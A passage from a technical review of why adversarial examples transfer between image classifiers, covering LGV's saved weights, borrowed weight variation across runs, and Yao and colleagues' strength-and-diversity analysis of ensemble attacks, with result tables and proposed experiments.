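Moving to the mean, without any sampling, accounts for 39.6 points of LGV's 50.1-point gain against another ResNet-50, but only 6.9 points of its 20.0-point gain against Inception v3. Replacing random noise with the saved weights adds 11.8 points against Inception v3, more than the mean and the noise together.

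Noise had already raised success against ResNet-50 to 90.2%, which left little room for improvement. Using the saved weights instead of noise removed 53% of the remaining failures against ResNet-50, but only 14% against Inception v3. The results therefore may not mean that a good centre matters most for similar targets and the choice of samples matters most for dissimilar ones.

The noise results only partly fit the flatness explanation. If a flatter centre and added noise helped in the same way, noise should help less around the mean than around the original network. It did against ResNet-50, where noise added 15.3 points to the original network and 5.3 to the mean. Against Inception v3, it added 1.3 points to both.

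Gubri and colleagues also used principal component analysis to sort the differences among the saved weights into independent directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each. They then rebuilt the surrogate with more and more of these directions. Against ResNet-50, each direction's contribution to the attack's success was nearly proportional to its variance, as expected under the Bayesian explanation if SGD's variation resembled the posterior's. Against Inception v3, all directions helped about equally. The results for VGG-19 and DenseNet-201 were in between.

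### Moving the saved variation to another network

The saved weights might help only because they all come from the same low-loss region. To test this, Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start. They subtracted the second run's mean from each of its saved weights, then added each difference to the first run's mean.

They also added the differences to an ordinary trained network, halving them because that network's loss is sharper. Without this scaling, the average attack success rate was 32.8 points below its best value. The table gives results with a cap on how much each pixel can change.

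| Centre | Variation around it | ResNet-50 target | Inception v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from LGV | Random noise | 90.4% | 13.4% |
| Mean from LGV | Differences from another run | 94.3% | 18.7% |
| Mean from LGV | Its own saved weights | 95.4% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary network | Random noise | 60.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary network | Half the differences from another run | 73.3% | 9.6% |

Over all eight targets and both kinds of limit, the borrowed differences beat random noise around the mean by 8.6 points on average, but were 7.5 points worse than the run's own saved weights. Around an ordinary network, they beat noise by 10.0 points on average. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the variation has useful properties around different solutions.

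This is surprising because independently trained networks order their hidden units differently, so a coordinated change to particular units in one should mean little in another. One possible explanation is that the borrowed differences, unlike isotropic noise, preserve the amount of variation in each layer.

Shuffling the borrowed differences within each layer would test this, because it would preserve the amount of variation in each layer but remove any finer structure. If the shuffled differences worked just as well, choosing a noise level for each layer would be enough to get most of the gain.

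### Splitting ensemble error into strength and diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study ensemble attacks in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. Their main analysis assumes only that the surrogates' and target's weights come from the same distribution, which need not be a Bayesian posterior. They define transferability error as how far an example's average loss over that distribution falls below the highest average loss possible within the perturbation budget.

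For squared loss, with a network output $f$ and true label $y$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Increasing either lowers the transferability error, so they recommend surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

However, a higher average loss doesn't always mean more successful attacks. Suppose the true label is +1 and a network is wrong when its output is negative. If three networks output −0.2, the example fools all of them, with an average loss of 1.44. If they output −1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean output is the same and the average loss rises to 1.76, but the example fools only one network.

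A second theorem bounds the error for an attack that uses $N$ surrogates. With probability at least $1-q$, the error is at most

$$4R_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{q}}.$$

$R_N$ measures the complexity of the surrogates, and $\beta$ is the largest possible loss. $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on each other and equals 1 if they are independent. The constant $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The bound falls with more surrogates and rises with the dependence between their weights, so it favours independent training over samples from one run.

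The bound is too loose to predict the size of the benefit. Even with independent surrogates and $q=0.05$, its second term exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are at least 92 networks. Experiments in this literature rarely use more than a few dozen.

Yao and colleagues tested the theory by attacking a ResNet-18 with ensembles of small fully connected and convolutional networks. Attack success rose as they added networks, up to 18. But the diversity term was about ten times smaller than the loss, and about 100 times smaller on CIFAR-10 when they varied the ensemble's size. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as they added networks.

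Yao and colleagues measured disagreement on adversarial examples that the attack had already optimised to fool the whole ensemble. Varied surrogates can still help by having different gradients during the attack, even if they end up agreeing on the wrong answer.

### Which predictions have evidence behind them

The explanations overlap, but they make some different predictions. The table compares these with the results here and in earlier experiments.

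| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | More accurate posterior samples transfer better | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst in a small MNIST test |
| Posterior | Copying the target's training helps if the architecture is the same | Ordinary VGG-19 surrogates beat cSGLD against a VGG-19 target |
| Posterior over weights | Gains are largest against the surrogate's own architecture | False for cSGLD on ImageNet |
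| Flatness | A flat centre transfers well without sampling | True for LGV's mean and for networks trained with SAM |
| Flatness alone | Every flatter network transfers better | False for LGV's individual saved networks |
| Ensemble theory | More surrogates help, especially independent ones | Deep ensembles improved with size, and 15 networks beat 15 cSGLD samples |

The VGG-19 result suggests that copying the target's training can matter more to an attacker than sampling the exact posterior.

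Varying the surrogate's weight decay would test the role of the prior. If the Bayesian explanation is right, attacks should succeed most often when the surrogate's weight decay matches the target's, provided that accuracy and flatness stay about the same. The misalignment hypothesis still lacks a measurement of the shift between networks' loss surfaces. An experiment could estimate this shift around the same images for many pairs of networks, then check whether attacks fail more often when it is larger.
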